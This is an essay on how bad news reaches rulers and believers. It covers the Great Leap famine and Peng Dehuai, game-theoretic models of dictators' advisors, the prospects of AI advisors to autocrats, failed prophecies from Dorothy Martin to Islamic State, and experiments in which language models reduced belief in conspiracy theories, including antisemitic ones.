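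At the end of 1958 the government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, almost double the previous year's. The true figure was about 200 million. The state based its demands for grain on the inflated claims, and in 1959 it collected about 40% of a harvest that had fallen to 170 million tonnes. It sold some of this grain back to the villages, but exported about 4 million tonnes.

Mao knew by early 1959 that officials were exaggerating. In April he wrote to rural officials, telling them to ignore impossible targets and saying that pressure from above was causing many of the lies. But in February he had endorsed a report from Guangdong that villagers were hiding grain. This belief was hard to refute, because an official who found an empty granary could conclude that the peasants had hidden the grain well.

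In July 1959 party leaders met at the mountain resort of Lushan, at first to correct the excesses of the Leap. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister and former commander of Chinese forces in the Korean War, had visited his home district in Hunan the previous winter and been shocked by what he found. On 14 July he sent Mao a private letter. He first praised the Leap's achievements, then described the false reports and the labour wasted on backyard steel furnaces, and blamed "petty-bourgeois fanaticism" for some of the mistakes.

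Mao had Peng's letter distributed to the whole meeting. In a speech on 23 July, he attacked its author and threatened to go to the countryside and raise a new army if the existing one sided with Peng. He also took responsibility for the chaos of the steel campaign and admitted that he understood little about industrial planning.

Mao did not dispute everything in the letter, and he seems to have objected mainly to what he thought Peng was trying to do. Peng had just toured the Soviet bloc. In June the Soviet Union had broken its promise to help China build an atomic bomb, and a few days after Peng wrote his letter, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly criticized the idea of communes. Mao suspected that Peng and Khrushchev were working together, although historians have found little evidence of it.

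The party condemned Peng and three others as an "anti-party clique", and in September Lin Biao replaced Peng as defence minister. The party then punished more than three million people in a campaign against "right opportunism". Local leaders who had begun to scale back the Leap raised their targets again, and most of the famine's deaths came after the meeting. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where about one person in eight died, officials intercepted letters about the starvation and beat villagers to make them hand over grain they did not have.

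### What Mao came to accept

By the second half of 1960 several major cities were within days of running out of grain. In November the leadership issued an emergency directive that returned small private plots to peasants and limited what communes could take from villages. In 1961 China imported more than five million tonnes of grain, largely from Canada and Australia. The communes closed their canteens, and Mao told senior colleagues to go to the villages and investigate. In early 1962 the party handed most farming decisions to teams of a few dozen households.

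These changes saved a great many lives, and Mao approved them. He had accepted that the harvest figures were false, that the communes were too large and that people were starving. At a conference of 7,000 officials in January 1962, the head of state, Liu Shaoqi, quoted peasants who called the disaster three parts natural and seven parts man-made. Mao gave a short self-criticism.

But Mao did not accept that collective farming was itself part of the problem. In Anhui and elsewhere, officials had let families farm plots under contract, and harvests had improved. Mao stopped this in the summer of 1962, and in September he told the party never to forget class struggle. He also blamed much of the catastrophe in Xinyang on class enemies who, he said, had taken over the local administration.

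Mao never admitted that Peng had been right to speak up. Even Liu, who told the conference that much of Peng's letter was accurate, insisted that Peng had plotted against the party. Liu and Peng both died as prisoners during the Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966 against supposed enemies within the party.

Mao had changed many policies while keeping his aims. An advisor who persuaded him in July 1959 might have brought the retreat forward by more than a year and saved millions of people, without having to talk him out of communism. But Peng gave him much of the relevant information at that time and failed to persuade him. By late 1960 the shortages threatened the cities, and Mao could back down without conceding anything to a rival.

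### Why punishing bad news corrupts later reports

A ruler who punishes bad news makes good news less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that three harvests in ten fail. If officials always report failures, a ruler who hears that the harvest is good can rely on it. If they are so frightened that they admit only one failure in ten, he will hear good news 97% of the time, and the chance that the harvest has failed anyway will be about 28%, almost the same as the 30% chance before he asked. He could discount what he hears, but he still wouldn't know which provinces were starving.

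Punishment also changes who gives advice. Economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin have studied why dictators surround themselves with incompetent people. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called an early version of their work a "toy model", meaning it gives a rough idea of how things work but no precise forecasts. Their *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2026) adds repression to the explanation.

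In their model, a dictator doesn't know whether his regime is vulnerable. He can choose a safe policy, which lowers his payoff, or a risky one, which doesn't. He loses power only if the regime is vulnerable and he has chosen the risky policy. To find out more, he appoints an advisor who receives a signal about the danger. The advisor's competence is the probability that this signal is correct, which ranges from 50% (a coin toss) to 100%.

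Even the most competent advisor may secretly sympathize with the opposition and betray the dictator by assuring him that he is safe. The advisor can hope for a reward from the new regime if the old one falls, but if it survives, the dictator finds out that the advisor lied.

Competence makes this gamble more attractive. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the regime is vulnerable 20% of the time. After a warning, an advisor whose signals are right 90% of the time can be 69% sure that the regime is vulnerable. An advisor whose signals are right only 60% of the time can be only 27% sure, and would probably stay loyal. Less competent advisors are therefore more likely to stay loyal to the dictator.

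Repression makes the problem worse. A dictator who has crushed his opponents faces fewer challenges, but whoever overthrows him has more reason to kill him. With more to lose, he cares more about loyalty, appoints less competent people and makes more mistakes. Egorov and Sonin conclude that even a fully rational dictator can end up in an "informational bubble". They cite the Great Leap and Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union as examples of disastrous choices by dictators.

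The model only partly fits Stalin and Mao. Its treacherous advisor says that all is well, whereas Kraval and Peng brought warnings. Its dictator has no doctrine to protect and would welcome any accurate information he could trust. But the model helps explain why Mao found Peng so threatening. Peng was an able general with his own standing in the army, and he would probably have known how to bring Mao down if he had wanted to.

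### An advisor that feels no fear

An AI has no family for the police to arrest, and it can't gain a post in the next government. If a ruler were sure that it served only him, he could use the most competent advisor available without worrying about betrayal, which would remove the trade-off between competence and loyalty in Egorov and Sonin's model. If he suspected that the best system served its foreign maker, the trade-off would return, and he might choose a worse system built by people he trusted.

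Frightening an AI is also unnecessary, because its owner can change it directly. The Soviet government had to rely on Kraval's death to frighten his successors, but engineers can retrain a model until it gives different answers, as some owners have already done. Even if they don't think of this as making it lie, they will gradually produce a system that tells the ruler what he already thinks if they correct every answer that annoys him as a fault. Brezhnev's statisticians reached a similar result without anyone threatening their lives.

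The people around the AI can still be afraid, so engineers may hesitate to report that the model contradicts the leader, and officials may feed it false data. An AI with only the reports of China's provincial leaders in 1958 would have had poor information about the harvest. It could still have worked out that no field yields a thousand tonnes of rice per hectare, and with satellite images it could have estimated the crop without those reports. It might also have noticed where the grain was going. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that the famine killed more people in places that produced more food per head, partly because the state set quotas from past harvests and did not adjust them when crops failed.

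Retraining also differs from execution because someone can keep a copy of the old model. A ruler who changed his mind, as Mao partly did in 1960, could consult the version he had rejected, whereas Stalin could not have consulted Kraval in 1939 because Kraval had been executed.

Researchers disagree about whether AI will give dictators better information. In a 2018 article, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI might favour tyranny because computers can process huge amounts of information in one place, which 20th-century central planners could not do. In *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace argued that AI could instead make dictators more deluded and more dangerous.

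Dictators lack the feedback that elections and a free press provide, so a machine that seems to reveal what their subjects want is tempting. But their subjects hide what they think, and a system that learns from their public statements may repeat the regime's own propaganda as if it were an objective finding. Farrell and colleagues accept that AI systems are biased in democracies too, but there the people harmed can protest, while the leaders of a dictatorship may never learn that anything is wrong.

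This essay appeared shortly before ChatGPT, and its argument applies best to systems that learn from data about a country's own population. A chatbot trained on text from all over the world has many other sources, but censorship can affect it too. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that authoritarian control of information carries over into the guardrails that determine what language models will discuss. A government that censors its country's chatbots to keep the public ignorant could also misinform its own officials, unless it keeps an uncensored version for itself.

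### When a ruler thinks his enemies built the advisor

Suppose a ruler is 95% sure that his doctrine is true. He asks an advisor that is right 99% of the time whether it is true, and the answer is no.

If he trusts the advisor completely, he should change his mind. Imagine 20,000 rulers in his position. The doctrine is true for 19,000 of them (95%), and the advisor wrongly denies it to 1% of these, or 190. It is false for the other 1,000, and the advisor correctly denies it to 990 of them. So 1,180 rulers hear a denial, and the doctrine is true for 190 of them. His confidence should fall from 95% to 190 ÷ 1,180, or about 16%.

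Now suppose that he thinks there is an even chance that enemies have rigged the advisor to deny the doctrine whether or not it is true. Half of the 20,000 rulers then have an honest advisor and half have a rigged one:

| Rulers who hear a denial | Doctrine true | Doctrine false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an honest advisor | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| From a rigged advisor | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
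| All | 9,595 | 995 | 10,590 |

The doctrine is true for 9,595 of the 10,590 rulers who hear a denial, so his confidence falls only to about 91%. The advisor is rigged in 10,000 of those cases, so he becomes about 94% sure that his enemies tampered with it. His reasoning is sound. Given what he already suspected, the denial is much stronger evidence that the advisor is rigged than that the doctrine is false.

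Repeating the advice would hardly help. Even after a hundred denials, the ruler's confidence in his doctrine would not fall below about 90%, because a rigged advisor would have given the same answers. Reducing his suspicion of rigging would help much more, but it would have to fall a long way. Even if he thought the chance of rigging was only 5%, he would still be 53% sure of his doctrine after a denial.

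An AI advisor's good record on other subjects would not do much to reassure a ruler who suspected sabotage, since a clever enemy would build an advisor that was accurate about everything except the doctrine. The ruler would need a check that the suspected enemies could not control. Kraval's comparison of the census with the village lists was careful, but his own staff carried it out, so it would have proved little to anyone who thought the agency was full of traitors. *Russia's New Census*, an August 1938 newspaper report from Moscow, relayed the official claim that a "gang of wreckers" led by Kraval had falsified the count.

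Stalin may not have believed this. If he knew the census was right, distrust was not his problem, and a better advisor would not have helped. Mao's suspicion of Peng looks more sincere. Much as in the example, the more forcefully Peng criticized the Leap, the more he seemed to Mao to be serving Moscow.

The same suspicion would make the ruler trust any advisor that agreed with him. If he is sure that a rigged advisor would deny the doctrine, he will conclude that one affirming it is honest, and his confidence will rise from 95% to more than 99.9%. At the conference in 1962, Lin Biao told the 7,000 officials that the country's troubles came from not following Mao's ideas closely enough. Mao praised the speech and later made Lin his chosen successor. In 1971 Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, and the party announced that he had plotted to assassinate Mao.

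## What happened when promised utopias and prophecies failed

Stalin and Mao could punish whoever brought them bad news, but a failed prediction is harder to suppress. If a leader has said that something will happen by a certain date, his followers can later see for themselves whether he was right, without trusting an expert or a machine. If they still believe him after the prediction fails, an honest advisor would seem to have little hope of changing their minds. For almost seventy years, the standard evidence that belief survives such failures, and even grows, was a study of a small group near Chicago that expected a flood.

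### Waiting for the flying saucers

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. The university forced him out shortly before the predicted flood because he had tried to convert student patients.

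The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers, and described the outcome in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). Martin sent her followers outside several times to meet saucers that did not come. Early on 21 December she reported a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, believers who had been avoiding reporters now contacted them to spread the news, and their faith was stronger than before.

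Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. If the prophecy was false, Laughead had lost his job for nothing. It was less painful to reinterpret the failure and look for converts, whose agreement would make the belief seem more likely to be true. The psychologists expected this only under five conditions:

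1. The person holds the belief deeply, and it affects how he acts.
2. He has done things because of it that he cannot easily undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, and he recognizes this.
5. Other believers support him afterwards.

A fanatical ruler could easily meet the first, second and fifth conditions. He has killed people for his doctrine and lives among officials who profess to share it. If the psychologists were right, proving him wrong might make him more zealous.

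### What the researchers left out

*Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concludes that the book's central claims were false and that the psychologists who wrote it knew this.

The group had been looking for converts long before the flood was due. The psychologists wrote that nobody published the announcement Laughead sent to more than fifty editors and publishers in August 1954, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. They also treated similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery salesman, which the psychologists presented as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive the first time they were expected, she spent an hour and a half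 with an airman, and the psychologists presented this as vigorous recruiting.

The researchers also influenced the group they were studying. One observer, Liz Williams, invented a dream in which a luminous man saved her from a flood, and Martin took the arrival of such strangers as confirmation of her beliefs. According to *Alarm Bells Went Off*, The Debrief's article about Kelly's findings, the psychologists and their observers made up a third of the group.

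Riecken had the most influence. Martin called him "Brother Henry" and told him he was God's favourite son. On the night the saucers failed to come, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt to explain their absence and walked out, leaving her in despair. Laughead followed and told him, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe." Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Festinger noted that Martin brightened and started writing, and the result was the message that the flood had been cancelled.

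Riecken acted as an affirming advisor would, and it seems to have worked. Kelly goes further and holds him responsible for the whole episode. The notes can't show what would have happened without him, and Martin had already begun to explain the failure away before he spoke. But they do show that her confidence fell and rose with the opinion of one man she saw as an authority.

The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly calls this recanting, though it sounds more like an attempt to save face. Martin later took the name Sister Thedra and gained new followers, who compiled 24 volumes of her teachings. The volumes contain no defense of the 1954 prophecy or of the message that explained its failure.

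She kept her wider beliefs. *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (Melton, 1985) quotes a message she issued in 1985, when she was in her mid-eighties, that again warned of fires and raging floods. The quoted lines give no date for these disasters. The Laugheads also kept believing in messages from space, and in May 1955 they waited for another saucer, which a different psychic had predicted.

The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to this deepening commitment to UFOs. Kelly replies in his article that only belief in Martin's specific prophecy should count, because the psychologists applied that standard to their historical examples. This is a fair criticism of the book, but with fanatics the wider belief matters more, because someone who still expects the destruction of the wicked can always find a new date for it.

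The theory of cognitive dissonance also rests on evidence from more than one group. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones, 2026) points to thousands of later experiments. In one from 1975, Christians who believed an article denying that Jesus was the son of God afterwards believed in his divinity more strongly. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) discusses a less favourable result, from an experiment that 39 laboratories ran with 4,898 participants. People who wrote an essay about tuition fees that contradicted their own opinion did shift towards what they had written. The theory predicts a larger shift among those given more choice about writing it, but the experiment did not find one. Critics replied that even the low-choice group had felt fairly free. In any case, writing such an essay is very different from giving up a job or killing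 people because of a prophecy.

### Other groups whose date passed

In a 1962 study, Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden described a Pentecostal church whose members went into fallout shelters to await a nuclear attack that never came. Of the 135 who went in, 103 stayed for 42 days. They came out saying that God had been testing them, but made no effort to win converts. Kelly lists this among the studies that found neither lasting conviction nor recruiting, but interviews suggested that the members' faith had held.

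Belief weakened more in a small Baha'i sect in Montana. Its leader, chiropractor Leland Jensen, predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980, and about 150 people planned to take shelter. Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, who wrote *When the Bombs Drop* (1983), joined them in the shelters with Jensen's permission. They judged that the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions, so his theory predicted that its members would become more fervent.

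Instead they became demoralized. About 80 people had attended a feast the night before the war was due. Attendance fell to 36 at the next one, in mid-May, and to 11 by late September. Some who had seemed completely convinced now said they had always had doubts. Jensen reset the date to 7 May and then to 22 or 23 May, and compared himself to Noah, who he said had also been wrong at first. He told his followers to teach as never before and brought a box of his books for them to hand out, but nobody took any.

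Yet six months later, Balch and colleagues could find only four defectors in Jensen's home town of Missoula. The other believers there still expected a war at some point, but talked less about it and more about living by Baha'i principles. Almost all the believers in other states left.

Balch and colleagues think the difference from other sects came from what happened in the first hours. Martin's followers were mostly in one house, and she soon gave them an explanation. The Pentecostals' leaders could talk to every shelter by intercom. Jensen's followers were scattered and heard his explanations late, by word of mouth. In Martin's group too, those who were alone when the prophecy failed were the most likely to leave. A ruler is seldom alone like this, because he has a staff to help him explain a failure.

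Jensen had also committed himself to the date far more than his followers had. He had written that any religion unable to name the day and hour lacked divine guidance. He later admitted that he had been "grasping at straws" with his last date, but he kept making predictions. Over the following decade the sect shrank a good deal and its predictions kept failing, as the title of a follow-up study indicates, *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997).

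Scholars disagree about how often groups survive a failed prophecy. Melton argues that they usually do, by deciding that the predicted event took place invisibly. In 1814 Joanna Southcott, a 64-year-old English prophet, announced that she would give birth to a holy child called Shiloh. She died without having a baby. A follower, George Turner, declared that God had taken Shiloh to heaven straight from the womb, and most of the movement stayed. Turner then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820. When this failed too, he lost his following to John Wroe, who said that Shiloh would return after a testing period of no fixed length.

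Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that researchers mostly study the groups that lasted, because those that dissolved leave less evidence. He finds that even in the published cases, the group most often dies. Of the five groups Melton offers as survivors, Kelly says two broke up at once, one lost many of its members and one left too little evidence to tell. He also finds that groups do better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible than when they rely on a leader's own revelations. Presumably this is because a believer can decide that someone misread the text and keep his faith in it.

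None of these groups governed anyone. A ruler can arrest people who point out that he was wrong, and his followers can't simply stop coming to meetings.

### Communism by 1980

In October 1961 the Soviet Communist Party adopted a programme that promised to build communism "in the main" by 1980. The programme is most associated with Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, but the idea was older. *Building communism by numbers*, by Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger, traces it to drafts from 1938 and 1947. The 1947 draft promised to overtake the main capitalist countries in manufacturing per head within twenty years. They suggest that Stalin's party may have held back from adopting any programme partly because it could not easily revise a published timetable without admitting failure.

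Writing from Moscow in July 1983, the journalist Mark Frankland listed the results in *Communism's many broken promises embarrass Andropov*. The table uses his figures, except for the outcome on productivity.

| Promise of 1961 | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A 35-hour working week | 1970 | About 40 hours in 1983 |
| Farm output three and a half times as high | 1980 | About 50% higher |
| Labour productivity twice the American level | 1980 | Still far below the American level |

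Khrushchev never had to explain this, because his colleagues removed him in 1964. His successor, Leonid Brezhnev, left the programme in force but announced that the country had reached "mature socialism", a new, long stage before communism. In 1983 the next leader, Yuri Andropov, told the Central Committee that parts of the programme showed "detachment from reality". In 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev, who had been a delegate at the 1961 congress, had the party adopt a new version that kept communism as the goal but gave no date.

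So the party took 25 years to withdraw a timetable, and it withdrew nothing else. This was somewhat reasonable. Suppose that in 1961 an official was 90% sure that communism would come eventually, and thought that if it did, there was an even chance it would arrive by 1980. When 1980 passed without it, his confidence should have dropped only to about 82%, because he had allowed for a late arrival. Three more missed deadlines with the same odds would have brought it down to 36%. Once the party stopped setting deadlines, its members had no more missed dates to lower their confidence.

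Historians generally think the broken promises damaged belief, though they differ about what replaced it. Anatoly Chernyaev, a senior party official who later advised Gorbachev, filled his diary in the 1970s with contempt for the ceremonies and speeches he helped to prepare. The anthropologist Alexei Yurchak argues in *Everything Was Forever, Until It Was No More* (2005) that many people repeated the official phrases without paying attention to their meaning, but sincerely valued some of the ideals behind them, such as equality and selflessness. In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), the historian Stephen Kotkin explains Gorbachev's reforms largely by his faith that socialism could still become humane. Gorbachev kept that faith even after hardliners in his own party tried to overthrow him in August 1991, telling reporters days later that the party could renew itself.

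It is hard to say how much of the lost belief was due to the programme. Officials also saw the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, widespread corruption and, if they could travel, the shops in Western cities. No reliable survey recorded what they believed, and those who wrote memoirs after 1991 had an incentive to claim they had always been sceptics.

### Yeltsin in a Texas supermarket

Boris Yeltsin's visit to a Houston supermarket is the most famous story of a communist official changing his mind. Yeltsin, a party member since 1961, made an unscheduled stop at a Randall's on 16 September 1989 after touring the city's space centre. According to the *Houston Chronicle*, he told the Soviets with him that there would be a revolution if people at home saw such shops. He wrote in his autobiography the next year that the full shelves had made him feel sick with despair for the Soviet people. His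 aide Lev Sukhanov remembered him sitting silently on the plane afterwards with his head in his hands, and believed that the last of Yeltsin's Bolshevik convictions collapsed then.

The visit had advantages over an advisor's report. Nobody had planned it, so Yeltsin had little reason to suspect his hosts had stocked the shelves to impress him. He could also compare the shop with those he had inspected as head of the party in Moscow.

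But Yeltsin had already begun to break with the party leadership before the visit. The leadership had dismissed him from the Moscow post in 1987 after he criticized the slow pace of reform. In March 1989 he won a seat in parliament by a huge margin while attacking the privileges of party officials, and by July he was a leader of the parliamentary opposition. He stayed in the party for ten months after the visit. Both accounts of his despair come from men who by then had political reasons to describe a conversion. The supermarket probably strengthened doubts he already had.

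Khrushchev had seen much the same thing when he visited a crowded supermarket in San Francisco in September 1959. Two years later he promised to overtake the United States. The Soviet economy was growing quickly, so he could treat American abundance as a target. Yeltsin had not set the deadline for reaching it, and by 1989 that deadline had long passed.

### The loss of Dabiq

Islamic State built much of its propaganda around the battle it expected at Dabiq. It named its English-language magazine after the town. In a November 2014 video, a masked fighter standing there boasted of burying an American hostage and said he was waiting for the rest of the American army. On 16 October 2016, Turkish-backed Syrian rebels took Dabiq after little resistance.

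The group's leaders had prepared for this by publishing a statement a few days earlier that called the fighting around the town the "lesser" battle of Dabiq, which would lead to the greater one later. This was easy to claim because the prophecy, which comes from a saying attributed to Muhammad, gives no date and describes an army of Romans, whereas the rebels were mostly Sunni Muslims. In May the group's spokesman, Abu Muhammad al-Adnani, had already told followers that they would be defeated only if they lost the will to fight, not if they lost cities.

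Islamic State's leaders seem to have worked out for themselves that they would lose the town. They changed what they said about the battle and gave up the ground, but they still expected final victory and still believed that their enemies deserved to die. Mao had also kept his aims when he retreated from the Great Leap Forward, but his retreat saved lives, while Islamic State went on killing people.

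Abu Ayyub al-Masri, an earlier leader who helped found the group's first "state" in Iraq in 2006, was less careful about dates. William McCants writes in *The ISIS Apocalypse* (2015) that al-Masri rushed to declare the state because he expected the Mahdi, a Muslim saviour, within a year. The Mahdi did not appear, and al-Masri died in 2010. His successors talked less about the Mahdi and more about the caliphate, an Islamic state under a single ruler. They could choose when to declare a caliphate, and they declared one in 2014.

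Ordinary members had more reason to compare the promised society with the real one. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* says that followers of such movements are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, and that many are capable of reform. In 2015 the researcher Peter Neumann collected the public statements of 58 people who had left Islamic State. They complained that it killed other Sunni Muslims, that its commanders were corrupt and that life there was harsh and disappointing. People who had joined to live in a just Islamic society could see that they weren't living in one. The statements show only why some people left, and defectors who hoped to avoid prison had a motive to sound disillusioned.

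Islamic State's leaders replaced their magazine *Dabiq*, named after a Syrian town, with *Rumiyah* about six weeks before they lost the town. *Rumiyah* means "Rome", and the group could not lose Rome because it had never come close to capturing it.

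## Experiments in which AI argues with believers in conspiracy theories

Since 2024, psychologists have run experiments in which believers in conspiracy theories talk alone with an AI that answers their particular reasons for believing. Believers whose prophecy has failed, by contrast, often have someone nearby to explain the failure away. Conspiracy theories explain important events as the secret work of powerful plotters. Some of those in the experiments, such as the theory that NASA faked the moon landings, have little to do with fanaticism, but others closely resemble what the Nazis said about Jews.

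### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

Many psychologists doubted that facts would change conspiracy theorists' minds. On the usual account, people hold these theories because they meet a need, such as the need to feel in control, which evidence does not address. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) proposed a simpler explanation, that nobody had given these people good enough counterevidence. A believer often knows more about the theory than the people who argue with him, and two believers may hold the same theory for quite different reasons. A large language model has some information about nearly all of those reasons.

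American volunteers recruited online each described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each description in one statement. Each volunteer then rated their confidence in the statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain. The researchers counted volunteers as believers only if they gave a rating of at least 50.

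Each believer then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo. The model's prompt included the believer's own reasons and instructions to talk him out of the theory. A control group talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats make better companions than dogs. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and afterwards participants rated the same statement again.

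Arguing with the AI reduced belief by about 20%, while belief in the control group hardly changed. In the first published figures, the gap between the groups was 16.8 points in one experiment and 12.3 in a second. The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound. These people had also become slightly more sceptical of 15 other conspiracy theories, most of which the AI had never mentioned.

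The researchers instructed the AI to argue one side, so it was not quite a truthful advisor, but it behaved much like one. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The AI did not talk these people out of their belief, although there were too few of them to estimate its effect precisely.

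The study later needed a correction. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a notice from the publisher of *Science*, Phelan explains that Costello, Pennycook and Rand had not screened participants quite as their article described, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. In September 2026 they issued a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which lists 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second after screening. The main analyses use the 2,044 who rated their belief both before and after the conversation, compared with the 2,190 believers counted in the original article.

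The paper still reports its main conclusions, that belief fell by about 20% and that this reduction lasted two months, held across many kinds of theory and extended to people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments.

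### How much belief is left

Someone who is 80% sure of a conspiracy theory and loses a fifth of that confidence ends up 64% sure, so he still thinks the theory is more likely true than false. A ruler who was 64% sure that a minority was plotting to destroy the nation might consider that ample reason to go on persecuting it.

Results varied widely around the average. MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) reports that about one participant in four disavowed the theory after the conversation, meaning that their belief rating ended below 50. Many others barely changed their ratings. When everything depends on one man, the one-in-four figure is more informative than the average, although someone who rates his belief at 45 is still some way from abandoning it.

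Many participants gave the highest possible rating, and people near the top of the scale also came down substantially. They moved more than they should have if the ratings are probabilities. In that case, a fall from 80 to 64 cuts the odds that the theory is true from 4 to 1 to about 1.8 to 1, and evidence of the same strength would bring someone who was 99% sure down only to about 98%. Apparently someone can say he is 100% certain and still be open to argument, which is a hopeful sign for anyone dealing with fanatics.

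The effect seems to have depended more on how much the theory mattered to someone than on how sure he was of it. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, the effect in the original analysis was only about 6 points. A fanatical ruler has built his career and his state on his doctrine, so he would presumably belong in this group.

### What the AI has to do

The AI's success might have had little to do with facts. Perhaps people deferred to a machine because it seemed neutral, or enjoyed having a patient listener, or simply gave in to the length of its replies. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested such explanations by changing one feature of the procedure at a time. They divided 1,290 believers among eight versions:

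| Version of the conversation with GPT-4 | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard, much as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| The AI informs people without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| The AI keeps its replies as short as it can | 13.8 |
| The researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| People know beforehand that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The statement people rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 |
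| People rate their belief before they describe their evidence | 10.3 |
| The AI tries to persuade people without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the counterevidence was the only change that made a clear difference. An earlier version of the paper, *Just the facts*, included 1,297 people and reported no effect without counterevidence, but the newer analysis finds a small one. The groups were too small to rule out differences of up to about 6 points from the other changes, so neutrality or brevity may matter somewhat.

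The results in the table are somewhat encouraging for a truthful advisor. It would have to disclose its intentions to a ruler who asked about them, but people who knew what the AI was trying to do still changed their minds. It also would not need to plead its case, since plain information seems to have worked about as well as persuasion.

When the researchers took its evidence away, the AI used stories and appeals to feelings. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. Hare's interpreter also wanted the camp commander to picture what would happen to the prisoners. The experiment measured what people believed, not what they wanted, so it doesn't test Hare's theory, but it suggests that thinking about victims does little to correct a factual mistake.

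In a second experiment, with 903 believers and the newer model GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation and by 1.4 after an unrelated one. Among people who received a single tailored message and could not reply, belief fell by 11.8 points. The researchers estimate that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect. A page in a ruler's morning briefing might therefore have most of the effect of a conversation with an AI.

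Costello and colleagues suggest that humans could be about as persuasive as AI if they had comparable evidence. If so, an AI's main advantage is that it can supply detailed evidence on many subjects. This would have been of limited use to Ivan Kraval or Peng Dehuai, who already had the relevant evidence about the Soviet population and the Chinese countryside.

The researchers also returned to data from 2024 on actively open-minded thinking, the openness to contrary evidence that Pennycook had measured in 2020. People who scored higher on it changed their minds more, but even those one standard deviation below average moved about 12 points further than the control group. Participants answered the open-mindedness questions about twelve days after talking to the AI, so the conversation may have affected their answers. Still, people who say in a survey that evidence shouldn't change their beliefs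 may change them anyway when shown evidence.

### Theories about Jews

The closest test of a fanatical ideology's factual premises is Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, published it. In January 2025 the researchers asked American adults about six claims, including these:

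- A secretive group with significant Jewish influence controls governments and media worldwide.
- Jewish interest groups are deliberately changing the American population in order to win elections.
- The historical evidence for the Holocaust is unreliable or exaggerated.

About half of those who completed the survey rated at least one of the six conspiracy theories as more likely true than false. These 1,224 people explained their belief in their own words and gave their evidence for it. Some then argued about it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while others discussed working from home with the same model. The rest also discussed working from home, but were then told that an AI had identified their belief as a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. This warning revealed the researchers' views but gave no arguments, so it showed how far people would change their answers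 just to please the researchers.

Arguing with Claude reduced belief in conspiracy theories about Jews by 13.1 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and by 9.3 points more than a warning did. This is close to the effect for theories about aliens or the Kennedy assassination, even though prejudice against Jews is centuries old.

The effect seems to have faded faster than in the 2024 study, however. Average confidence among those who had argued with Claude fell from 82.3 to 67.4 and had risen to 70.3 about five weeks later, so about 80% of the drop remained. But belief had meanwhile fallen in the control group too, and the researchers estimate that only about half of the original effect remained.

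Pennycook said in 2024 that "any number of beliefs based on poor evidence" might yield to this method. Tailoring the arguments helps because people gave different reasons for their beliefs. Of the claims that participants made in support of the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians, 60% came from only one person each, so a government pamphlet could not have answered them all.

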